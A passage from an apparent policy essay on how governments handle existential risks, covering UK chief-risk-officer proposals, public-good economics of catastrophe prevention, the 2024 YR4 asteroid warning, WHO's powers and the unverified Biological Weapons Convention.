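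Departments also neglect risks they are responsible for. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, interviewed officials after the pandemic and found that departments struggled to prioritise these risks against day-to-day pressures. Central coordination was weak, and there was so little outside scrutiny that preparedness was generally assessed only when a crisis arrived.

### A chief risk officer, three lines of defence and a share of GDP

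In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, another British think tank, proposed remedies for these problems in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021). *Future Proof* argued that the pandemic gave the country a chance to prepare for extreme risks in general, because governments tend to prepare for the last disaster. The Future of Humanity Institute noted when it announced the report that British plans before Covid-19 had assumed an influenza pandemic, which left the government poorly prepared for a coronavirus.

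The best-known proposal is a chief risk officer. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* describes an official with the power to examine government policy for what could go very wrong. Many banks and insurers have one, who challenges colleagues whose job is to take risks.

The officer would be part of a system of three lines of defence, which also comes from the corporate world. The Future of Humanity Institute (2021) proposed this system for the British government in a working paper. In the first line, departments manage the risks they own. In the second, the chief risk officer and a central staff set standards, question the departments' estimates and look for risks that have no owner. In the third, an independent body audits the other two.

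Suppose a new technique makes it much easier to build a dangerous virus. The health department might overlook it because no outbreak has happened, and the science department might see mainly a promising technique. Under the proposal, the chief risk officer would have to notice that neither department had taken responsibility for the risk and assign it to one of them. The auditors would later check whether that department had acted. Separating these jobs matters because a department that judges its own preparations has an obvious reason to be generous.

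In the third proposal, Ord and colleagues wanted countries to set aside a fixed percentage of GDP for extreme risks, as NATO members do for defence. (They also proposed an international treaty.) Preparation for rare disasters is easy to cut, since the cut saves money immediately and usually does no visible harm for years. A fixed share would protect the funding. But a spending target rewards spending whether or not the money reduces risk, and a finance ministry can meet the target by relabelling money it would have spent anyway.

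In a later paper, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer suggested that chief risk officers from around the world should meet every year to compare their assessments. This would only be useful once several countries had a chief risk officer.

### What the British government adopted

A House of Lords committee examined the same problems in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021. The committee supported a government chief risk officer, who would head a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience. It also criticised as too short the two-year period over which officials then assessed all risks.

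The House of Lords committee differed from Ord and colleagues in emphasis. It thought the government should spend less effort on forecasting separate risks and more on "generalised resilience", meaning a society that can cope with whatever happens. This is the better approach for unknown risks, and food reserves or backup communications would help in many disasters. But resilience helps only once a catastrophe has begun. Prevention is the only real protection against a danger that would leave no survivors, or against a permanent loss of control over AI.

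The government accepted parts of this. In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, it created a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement on risk. It also extended the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years. The Head of Resilience is Britain's closest equivalent to a chief risk officer, but the post is far less independent than the Lords had in mind, and departments are still responsible for their own risks.

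In July 2025 the government published two more documents, the *Resilience Action Plan* and the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The plan promised to measure the country's resilience better, give the public more help to prepare, and strengthen public services, all within the existing system of lead departments. The analysis covers 26 long-term pressures, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, which fit poorly in the register because of its short time horizon.

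The second document is an improvement, since some officials now have to look decades ahead. Yet dividing risks into acute and chronic leaves a gap. An engineered pandemic could be among the most likely causes of catastrophe this century, but it is too unlikely in any five-year period to stand out in the register and too sudden to count as a chronic pressure.

The third line of defence is missing. In July 2024 the Covid-19 public inquiry recommended an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and assess it, but the 2025 plan did not set one up. The second line also still looks weak. The Oxford Martin School's *Why the UK must reimagine resilience*, which draws on roundtable discussions about climate risks from abroad, calls for "a clear institutional home" for resilience with enough political weight to coordinate strategy. The Lords asked for much the same in 2021.

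Britain has not reserved a share of GDP for extreme risks. The nearest equivalent is a NATO target. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise spending on defence and security to 5% of GDP by 2035, and up to 1.5% of GDP may go to a broad category that includes civil preparedness and resilience. Governments can also count spending on ports, cyber security and support for the arms industry in this category, so the target does not guarantee any spending on existential risk.

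### Singapore, Switzerland and New Zealand

Some smaller countries perform individual functions better than either the United States or Britain. Singapore, for example, is strong in foresight. It began a programme of risk assessment and horizon scanning in 2004, after a terrorist plot and the SARS epidemic, and in 2009 it opened a Centre for Strategic Futures, which is now part of the Prime Minister's Office. The centre's staff look for potential surprises that would affect several ministries, and train other officials to do the same. Their work covers many kinds of risk, but its purpose is to prepare Singapore for them. The centre has no mandate to reduce the risks it finds, most of which arise far outside a city-state's control.

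Switzerland is stronger on assessment and response. Its Federal Office for Civil Protection compares more than 40 natural, technical and social hazards on a single scale of likelihood and damage. In the 2020 edition, a long electricity shortage and a pandemic ranked as the largest risks. Switzerland also has about nine million shelter places, roughly one per resident, and the law requires companies to hold reserves of essential goods. The shelters would protect people from fallout for days or weeks. The food reserves would last for months, but a nuclear winter could disrupt harvests for years.

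The most relevant idea in New Zealand is Boyd and Wilson's 2021 proposal for a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, a post the country has not created. The idea makes particular sense there because they also found that New Zealand and Australia are among the islands most likely to keep producing enough food after a nuclear winter. If one of these countries prepared well for its own survival, it might also preserve knowledge and institutions that others could use to rebuild. A national plan could then protect humanity's long-term potential even if that was not its purpose.

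### Whose survival, and from whom

The policies that best protect one country usually differ from those that best protect the world. The UK Government's *Resilience Strategy Call for Evidence* described the safety of UK nationals as the government's first duty. The American annex is likewise a plan for the civilian population of the United States. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so a planner who counts only British lives will leave out more than 99% of the deaths that a global catastrophe would cause, along with all later generations. That planner may properly choose a vaccine stockpile for Britain over better laboratory safety abroad, even if safer laboratories would do far more to prevent an engineered pandemic.

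States also create some of the risk. The British register includes a scenario called "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK", but its public version has no scenario for a miscalculation by Britain, which has had nuclear weapons since 1952. A government has good reasons to keep such an assessment secret, but secrecy also means that neither Parliament nor the public can ask whether the arsenal makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely.

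American law imposes the same limit. Willis and colleagues list reducing the number and power of nuclear weapons among the ways to make nuclear war less likely. The Secretary of Homeland Security must involve the Departments of Defense and Energy in the assessment, but has no say over the nuclear weapons that Defense operates and Energy builds. AI presents a similar conflict. Willis and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could result in human disempowerment, but in his introduction to the 2026 resilience strategy, Trump listed the faster build-out of AI among his administration's achievements.

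## Why has no one been given the task?

A government that makes an existential catastrophe less likely protects every other country too, and cannot charge them for it. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others to act. This is the usual explanation for why nobody has taken on the task, and it accounts fairly well for the world's neglect of expensive measures. It doesn't explain why large, rich countries neglect cheaper measures whose benefits to their own people would exceed the cost, so there must be other causes too.

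### A benefit that reaches every country

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. The economist Scott Barrett applied the idea to relations between countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A state can supply a public good such as national defence because it can tax its citizens, including those who would rather let their neighbours pay. There is no world government to tax countries, so their contributions are voluntary, and each country benefits whether or not it contributes.

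Suppose a measure would reduce the chance that everyone dies by one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would save 8,200 lives in expectation. The economist Charles Jones (2025) writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. The table applies that value to everyone.

| Population | Lives saved in expectation | Value | Worth paying $20 billion alone? | Worth paying $1 billion alone? |
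|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (the world) | 8,200 | $82 billion | Yes, if it could act as one | Yes |
| 1.4 billion | 1,400 | $14 billion | No | Yes |
| 340 million | 340 | $3.4 billion | No | Yes |
| 5 million | 5 | $50 million | No | No |

If the measure costs $20 billion, the world would gain a net $62 billion, but no country would gain by paying for it alone. If it costs $1 billion, any country with more than 100 million people would gain even if it paid the full cost.

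Barrett states the general rule for goods that countries either supply in full or not at all. If the benefit to the country that gains most is greater than the cost, someone will probably supply the good. If only the combined benefit to several countries is greater than the cost, they need to coordinate. Two countries may be enough. If each had 1.4 billion people, they could split the $20 billion bill, each paying $10 billion for a benefit worth $14 billion.

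Valuing every life at $10 million overstates what poorer countries would pay. If a country of 1.4 billion people valued a life at $1 million, its benefit would be $1.4 billion, less than the benefit to a rich country with a quarter of its population. So the United States probably has the strongest incentive to act alone.

Most protection can also be bought in larger or smaller amounts. A country of 340 million should keep buying it until the next one-in-a-million reduction in risk costs $3.4 billion, whereas the world as a whole should continue until it costs $82 billion. Free-riding is a problem for measures between these two prices, which are worth their cost to humanity but not to any one country.

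### What one state could do alone

The problem depends on whose efforts count as well as on cost. Barrett divides public goods into those that depend on the best single effort, those that depend on the weakest link, and those that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts.

*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett's short article for Resources, illustrates the types with an asteroid, smallpox and climate change. If astronomers found that a massive asteroid would hit the Earth in 25 years, a single country would have enough reason to pay for deflecting it, and one successful attempt would save everyone. Smallpox was different because the virus could spread again from any country where it survived. Climate change depends on the world's total emissions, and when Barrett wrote, neither the United States nor China was responsible for more than a quarter of the problem.

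The next table extends this reasoning to other existential risks.

| Measure | Whose efforts count | Could one state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Deflecting an asteroid | The best single effort | Yes, with the right technology |
| Inventing a vaccine, or a way to grow food under a darkened sky | The best single effort | Yes, though others would have to use it |
| Keeping dangerous pathogens out of the wrong hands | The weakest link | No |
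| Cutting greenhouse gases | The sum of all efforts | No |
| Avoiding nuclear war | Restraint by each nuclear-armed state | No, though each can lower its own share of the risk |
| Not deploying AI that nobody can control | Restraint by every developer able to build it | No |

Pandemics appear in two rows because prevention and treatment depend on different efforts. Barrett expects countries to underinvest in preventing bioterrorism. Each country receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit from its own precautions and cannot rely on every other country to take them, so it tends to spend on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. A planner responsible only for British lives would make the same choice.

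Restraint can be even harder to obtain than money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. If the technology destroys everyone, each rival loses just as much whether it deployed first or second, so only the advantage of being first affects its choice between the two. In the model, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which the rivals deploy even though society loses on balance. This result depends on each rival expecting the other to deploy anyway. Where that holds, sharing the cost of safety would not be enough, because each rival would still have a reason to deploy first.

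Smallpox eradication is a useful test of the public-good explanation because the incentives were unusually good. Barrett reports that eradication needed about $100 million in outside assistance over roughly ten years, and saved the United States alone about $150 million every year afterwards. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home but had to keep vaccinating while it existed elsewhere. Voluntary contributions were still meager, and the official history of the campaign describes the gap between success and failure as "a narrow one". Free-riding may be part of the reason, since each rich country could hope that another would pay. But with returns this high, it is hard to believe that governments were calculating their national interest correctly.

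A public assessment of total existential risk also depends on the best single effort, because one country could produce it and every other country could read it. The public-good argument gives other countries an excuse for not duplicating the work, but it doesn't explain why no large country has done it well.

### What cost-benefit analysis already justifies

Free-riding alone would not stop a country from paying for protection whose benefits to its own citizens exceed the cost. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States spends far less than the benefits to Americans alone would justify. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to major regulations.

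Their argument has four steps:

1. Estimate the risk. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) gives about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade is then about 1%, some ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
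2. Choose measures and add up the cost. Their list includes prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
3. Estimate the effect. They assume that the package would lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total.
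4. Put a value on the benefit. The reduction saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years brings this down to $646 billion.

The package passes the test, with benefits that exceed its cost by $246 billion, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose most of these figures to be cautious. They think a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

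The third step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This appeals to intuition and relies on the risk being high to begin with. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the true risk were 0.1% per decade instead of 1.85%, the package would have to remove more than half of it to break even, which seems unlikely.

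The case for the pandemic measures is stronger. They account for over 90% of the itemised cost, and Shulman and Thornley show that they can be judged without most of the catastrophic estimates. Covid-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. So the United States appears to spend too little even on preventing the kind of disaster it has just experienced.

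Spending $400 billion to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points works out to $400 million for each one-in-a-million reduction. On the cautious assumptions, each such reduction is worth about $646 million to the United States. The United States would therefore gain even if it paid alone, so free-riding by other countries gives it no good reason to refuse.

The same measure might not be worthwhile for a smaller country. At the same price and effect, a country that valued each life as much as the United States does would need about 204 million people to break even, or 41 million if the reduction were 0.5 points. On the cautious figures, then, the public-good problem could explain inaction in Britain but not in the United States. It would explain American inaction only on more expensive measures, such as Shulman and Thornley's example of one that costs $1 trillion for the same 0.1 points, which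 is too much for the United States but worthwhile for a coalition.

Actual spending is much lower than any of this. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, according to Shulman and Thornley, and much of that did little against the most extreme threats. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that the world spends less on existential risk than on ice cream, a market of about $60 billion a year. The staff who support the Biological Weapons Convention had a budget of $1.4 million, half the cost of running an average McDonald's.

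The contrast is greatest for AI. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk below $100 million a year. Jones finds that even if future generations count for nothing, spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the scenarios he considers. For the United States, that is around $300 billion. He compares this with Covid-19, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that a planner acting for all of society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a low risk of AI catastrophe.

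That last figure is what it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely, and nobody knows how to do that. Jones's answer also depends on how effective the spending would be. These models show that money for AI safety is scarce compared with the stakes, but not how much a finance ministry could usefully spend next year.

### People who cannot vote yet

An existential catastrophe would also prevent all future lives. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans have existed for about 200,000. If humanity lasted the remaining 800,000 years with 100 million births a year, another 80 trillion people would be born. The 8.2 billion people alive today would be about one in 10,000 of those with a stake in preventing a catastrophe. Future people cannot vote or pay a government or company to protect them. Ord sees this as the free-rider problem extended over time, because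 the generation that pays for protection receives only a small part of the benefit.

Standard analysis also gives little weight to people in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley report that American agencies discount future costs and benefits at rates between 2% and 7% a year. At 7%, a life saved a century from now counts for about 1/870 as much as a life saved today, and at 3% it counts for about 1/19 as much.

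*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that thinking about extinction could even make people less patient. People who care about their family line have a reason to save beyond their own lifetime, because their children can enjoy what they leave behind. Extinction would remove that reason. In the paper's model, a family of constant size that weights all generations equally discounts the future at a rate equal to the yearly risk of extinction. A greater risk therefore makes saving and investment less attractive, including investment in preventing extinction.

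This effect is probably small at the levels of risk that most researchers discuss. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century is about 0.18% a year if spread evenly, and Growiec and Prettner note that economists usually set the discount rate for a whole economy at around 5%. Someone who already discounts the future by 5% a year will hardly behave differently at 5.18%.

The political weakness of future people also cannot explain why governments neglect measures that are worth their cost to the living. It much better explains the lack of what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods". Their main example is a large refuge where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. It would save almost none of today's population, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it might save humanity's long-term potential.

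Present voters could still choose to pay for refuges. If Americans were willing to contribute $5 each per year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley also cite a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. People seem to care about later generations when someone raises the subject, but the respondents didn't have to pay anything, as they would with a tax.

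### Disasters without a precedent

*The tragedy of the uncommons*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), attributes the institutional gap to a lack of experience. In a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. Societies can watch this happen and learn to cooperate. Wiener's "tragedy of the uncommons" concerns catastrophes so rare that nobody gets the chance to learn from them.

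Wiener gives several reasons why people neglect existential risks. They struggle to imagine what they have never seen, which he calls the unavailability heuristic. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths, an effect known as mass numbing. And the threat of punishment deters little if the disaster would also destroy the courts.

The first is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of the letter R, which appears more often as the third letter of English words than as the first. Most people guess the reverse because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The same habit leads people to overestimate rare causes of death, which produce victims and news reports. It can have the opposite effect on existential risk, because human extinction has produced neither.

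Covid-19 supports the idea that governments prepare for what they remember. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's written evidence to Parliament, included research by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who found that countries that had experienced SARS had better plans for the new coronavirus. Britain's risk register had put the toll from an emerging infectious disease at up to 100 deaths. Hilton and Baylon warned that preparing only for another pandemic would repeat the mistake, since the next catastrophe could be a solar storm or a global food shortage. Falling concern about pandemics in the UN's surveys suggests that memory also fades.

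Nuclear war is harder to fit into this explanation. No global nuclear war has ever happened, yet it dominates the mentions of existential risk that Boyd and Wilson counted at the UN. Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis probably gave people enough to picture, so a hazard can get attention without a full precedent if something smaller and vivid has already happened. But that attention has not led governments to make anyone responsible for existential risk as a whole. Wiener's account explains why some hazards are neglected better than it explains why no one has this overall responsibility.

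People may also treat humanity's survival so far as proof that the danger is small. Growiec and Prettner think this is a common reason for dismissing extinction risk in research and policy debates. One problem is survivorship bias, since anyone looking back will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was. The record with nuclear weapons proves even less because it is so short. If they had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would still have had about a 45% chance of surviving 80 years with them. Near misses are more informative because they leave people alive to study them.

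### Divided mandates and senior officials

Governments and international organisations divide their work by subject. According to the preface to *Cross-Cutting Issues*, this builds expertise but can also lead to missed opportunities and wrong priorities. Smallpox eradication, for example, may have been possible only because of a pause in Sudan's long civil war, and intervening in a war was outside the World Health Organization's mandate.

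Saying that nobody has the whole task because everyone has a part of it is partly circular, but it does help explain why the gap in responsibility persists. An official who spends time on another department's hazard neglects the work their superiors will judge them on, and gets little credit if no catastrophe happens.

Shulman and Thornley describe a similar problem among citizens. Almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who campaigns for one bears much of the burden and receives a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians also have little to gain while voters know little about the risks. So the public-good problem exists even inside a country that would benefit from acting alone. The state can force everyone to pay once it has decided to act, but someone has to persuade it first. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't solve this, because an agency can only assess a measure that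 someone has proposed.

Ord describes officials who felt that existential risk was "above my pay grade", a reaction that free-riding doesn't predict. A free-rider would say that another country ought to pay, whereas these officials thought that someone more senior ought to decide. In the passage that Bayesian Investor's *Book review* quotes, Ord attributes their reaction to "the sheer gravity of the issue". That is a reasonable attitude for a junior official, but senior politicians have few people above them, and no international body has the task either.

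This impression comes from private conversations, not a survey, and some of the officials may have been politely ending a discussion. But it fits what Hilton and Baylon found in Britain, where no set process or oversight body ensured that departments' risk plans were adequate. Ord proposed to Parliament a version of the three lines of defence in which a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks would have led the second line as "a single point of accountability".

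Ord put the total cost of the three lines at £8.26 million a year, or about $11 million. With a life valued at $10 million, the arrangement would be worth this to Britain if it lowered the yearly chance of everyone dying by about one in 60 million. At that price, neither the expense nor free-riding by other countries is a convincing reason to turn it down. Politics was probably the bigger obstacle, because several departments would have had to accept a new supervisor, and no minister in office stood to gain much from creating one.

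## What happens when one hazard has a responsible body?

Governments have been more willing to make institutions responsible for single hazards than for existential risk as a whole, but the results vary widely. In January 2025 astronomers warned UN member states about an asteroid that had a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth nearly eight years later. The treaty that bans biological weapons, by contrast, has no inspectors.

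| | Asteroids | Pandemics | Biological weapons | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the mandate | A warning network, an advisory group of space agencies and, in the United States, NASA | The World Health Organization (WHO) | The states that joined the 1972 convention, with no organisation of their own | The International Atomic Energy Agency for the spread of weapons; nobody for existing arsenals |
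| Staff and budget | A handful of NASA staff; over $300 million in 2026, mostly for one telescope | Thousands of staff and $4.2 billion for 2026–27, for all its health work | Three staff in 2019 | About 2,500 staff and over €400 million a year, for all its nuclear work |
| Monitoring | Continuous and public | States report their own outbreaks | No inspections | Inspections, mainly in states without nuclear weapons |
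| Power to act | Advice only | Can declare an emergency and make recommendations | Complaints to the Security Council | Referral to the Security Council |
| Is the worst case covered? | Partly: most of the largest asteroids are known, but there is little preparation for an impact | Barely: the system assumes that states keep working | On paper: the ban has no size limit | No: a UN panel is studying the effects |

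### Who looks for asteroids

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) collects and checks observations from space agencies, universities and individual astronomers. It had 61 signatories from 28 countries (IAWN, 2025). If the network finds a threat, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a forum of space agencies, works out what spacecraft could do about it. A UN committee endorsed the plan for both bodies in 2013, but neither can order a government to act. NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office runs the network and pays for much of the searching.

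NASA has the clearest mandate. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that NASA had found about 45% by April 2025, up from 24% in 2014. Only one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor, was overseeing NASA's planetary defense office.

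The main remedy is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects asteroids by their heat. NASA expected the project to need $174.2 million in 2023, but it got $90 million. Shortfalls like this pushed the launch back from 2026 to 2028 and raised the cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The NASA Office of Inspector General attributes part of the problem to the planetary defense office's place within NASA, where it competes for money with exploration missions that many scientists value more.

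So a legal mandate did not guarantee the money or the result. It made the failure easy to see, because Congress had set a number and a date, and Congress now requires NASA to report every year until it reaches 90%. Existential risk as a whole has no such target, so nobody could hold a government to account for it in this way.

Funding has since improved. Congress gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reported that a House committee proposed at least $283.7 million for 2027. In October 2026, NASA was still preparing the spacecraft's sunshade (NASA, 2026). Longer-term funding looks less secure. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) projects that total planetary defence spending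 will fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, as work on the telescope ends.

### The asteroid that passed the 1% threshold

The system had its first real test with 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the episode for NASA from 900 emails and interviews with 36 experts.

1. **27 December 2024.** A NASA-funded telescope in Chile found the asteroid two days after its closest approach. It had come from the daytime sky, where telescopes on the ground can see very little. Observers in Arizona, Australia and Japan confirmed it within hours, one of them an independent astronomer with a 26-centimetre telescope. Three computing centres, one at NASA and two in Europe, soon put the chance of an impact in December 2032 at about 0.05%.
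2. **27 January 2025.** The three centres agreed that the chance had passed 1%. At that level, the network must issue a warning about any object more than 10 metres wide.
3. **28 January.** NASA notified the White House, FEMA and other parts of the American government, adding "This is not an exercise."
4. **29 January.** The network sent its first ever formal warning to SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a 1.3% chance of impact and said that the blast could cause damage up to 50 km away. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia.
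5. **30 January.** The UN office passed the warning on to member states.
6. **31 January and 5 February.** SMPAG met twice and decided that it was too early to recommend a space mission.
7. **18 February.** NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1%. The two European centres had 2.8% and 2.3%.
8. **24 February.** The network gave the all-clear. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004%, or about 1 in 26,000.

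The probability rose for seven weeks even though the asteroid was always going to miss. Early observations leave a long range of places where an asteroid might be on the date in question, and further observations shrink that range. While the Earth is still inside it, the Earth takes up a growing share of it, so the calculated chance of a collision goes up. Once the Earth falls outside the range, the chance drops almost to zero. A NASA analyst had expected the rise, and in mid-January calculated a 70% chance that the probability would pass 1%.

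The warning worked well partly because the members had agreed on the 1% threshold years earlier, so nobody had to decide under pressure whether an alarm would be embarrassing. SMPAG's threshold for planning a mission was less firm. It is a chance of impact above 1% and a size above 50 metres, and the size was then estimated at 40 to 90 metres. The group treated the threshold as guidance and waited, because it expected better data by May and thought it would lose little time.

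Waiting turned out to be right, but it left less room for error than the outcome suggests. The asteroid was about to become too faint to see and would not be visible again until June 2028, only four and a half years before the possible impact. If the chance of impact had still been 3% in May 2025, governments would have had to choose between building a spacecraft they would probably not need and losing three years of preparation. Borzych reports that a mission to inspect the asteroid could in theory have left in December 2025, but nobody could have built one so quickly.

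After the all-clear for Earth, the asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon rose to 4.3%. Debris from such an impact might have endangered astronauts and spacecraft, but neither the network nor NASA's office had a mandate to monitor lunar impacts. Barbee (2025) looked at possible missions anyway and found that deflecting the asteroid appeared impractical, though breaking it up was an option. In March 2026, new observations ruled out a lunar impact, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

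An asteroid of this size could destroy a city, but not civilisation. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that an asteroid would have to be about 1 km wide to cause global cooling. Astronomers have already found most asteroids that large, which is probably the best thing anyone has done about a natural existential risk. Deflecting one would be much harder than finding it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) describes the first close images of the result, which show a crater across the full width of one side. But an asteroid 1 km wide has about 290 times the volume of Dimorphos.

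With little warning, a nuclear explosion might be the only way to move an object that big. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, and no institution has the authority to order one. States would probably find a way around the treaty if the alternative were a global catastrophe, but they would have to agree on it after the threat had been discovered.

### What the World Health Organization can declare

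WHO has far more money and staff than the asteroid bodies. It also has a stronger legal basis, the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. A government that detects an unusual outbreak must assess it, and must notify WHO within 24 hours if it may be an international emergency. WHO's Director-General then consults a committee of outside experts and decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. Since September 2025 the Director-General has also been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm.

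When WHO declares an emergency, it warns governments that the danger is serious and issues recommendations on matters such as travel and testing, which governments don't have to follow. They are legally required to report outbreaks and maintain basic surveillance, but WHO cannot punish a country that fails to do so or send in investigators without its consent.

Covid-19 showed both weaknesses. WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, when WHO knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. Most governments did little for several weeks, and an independent panel chaired by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf later called February 2020 a lost month. When a WHO team reached Wuhan a year after the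 outbreak began, Chinese officials did not give it the raw data it requested on early patients.

An earlier declaration might have helped, but a week's delay by WHO did less harm than a month's delay by governments. The main difference from 2024 YR4 is access to information. Anyone with a good enough telescope can check where an asteroid is, but WHO depends on the country where an outbreak began to report it, and that country can lose trade and tourism by doing so.

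The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, was meant to fix some of the failures in the response to Covid-19. Its most disputed part is an annex on sharing pathogens, which WHO (2026) describes as a core element. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating companies would set aside a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests for WHO to distribute, and would donate at least half of that share. Poorer countries want firm guarantees because many of them waited months for Covid-19 vaccines. Countries with large drug industries worry about conditions that would slow research or discourage companies from taking part.

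PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists eight rounds of talks on the annex between July 2025 and May 2026. At the end of the last round, WHO (2026) announced that negotiators needed more time, and the World Health Assembly agreed later that month. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect. Even then, it would not let WHO order a lockdown or change a country's laws.

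The United States will probably not be among them. It gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving WHO, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. It had been WHO's largest funder, and the other members cut the planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. Rhodes and Kemp worried that losing a major partner could also interrupt work on asteroids. Asteroid defence depends even more heavily on the United States than WHO did, so a single US budget could end its good record.

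WHO's system also suits natural outbreaks better than the engineered pandemics that Ord considers much more dangerous. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible could release a pathogen in several cities at once, and the country where it appeared first might not know where it came from. Sharing samples quickly would still help to produce a vaccine, but it wouldn't stop the attack, which is a task for the institutions that deal with weapons.

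### Chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons do not

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention does much the same for chemical ones. Rhodes and Kemp compared the two conventions' resources in 2019. The chemical convention's body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, had about 500 staff and €70 million a year, and verification by inspectors was one of its core roles. The biological convention had a support unit of three people and no means of verification. A review conference in 2022 added one post to the unit.

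A pathogen that could end civilisation is a far greater danger than any chemical weapon, so these resources are not in proportion to the risk. One technical reason for the mismatch is that biological weapons are harder to detect through inspections. A militarily useful chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes and needs large factories. Pathogens multiply, so an attacker could start with a tiny sample, and the equipment for growing them is also used to make vaccines. A laboratory could therefore pass an inspection and still be able to produce a weapon a week later.

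Politics mattered too. States spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats. Their doubt about catching cheats had some force, but even inspections that catch only some cheats make cheating slower and riskier.

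The Soviet Union showed how little a ban can achieve without inspections. It helped bring the Biological Weapons Convention into force in 1975, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

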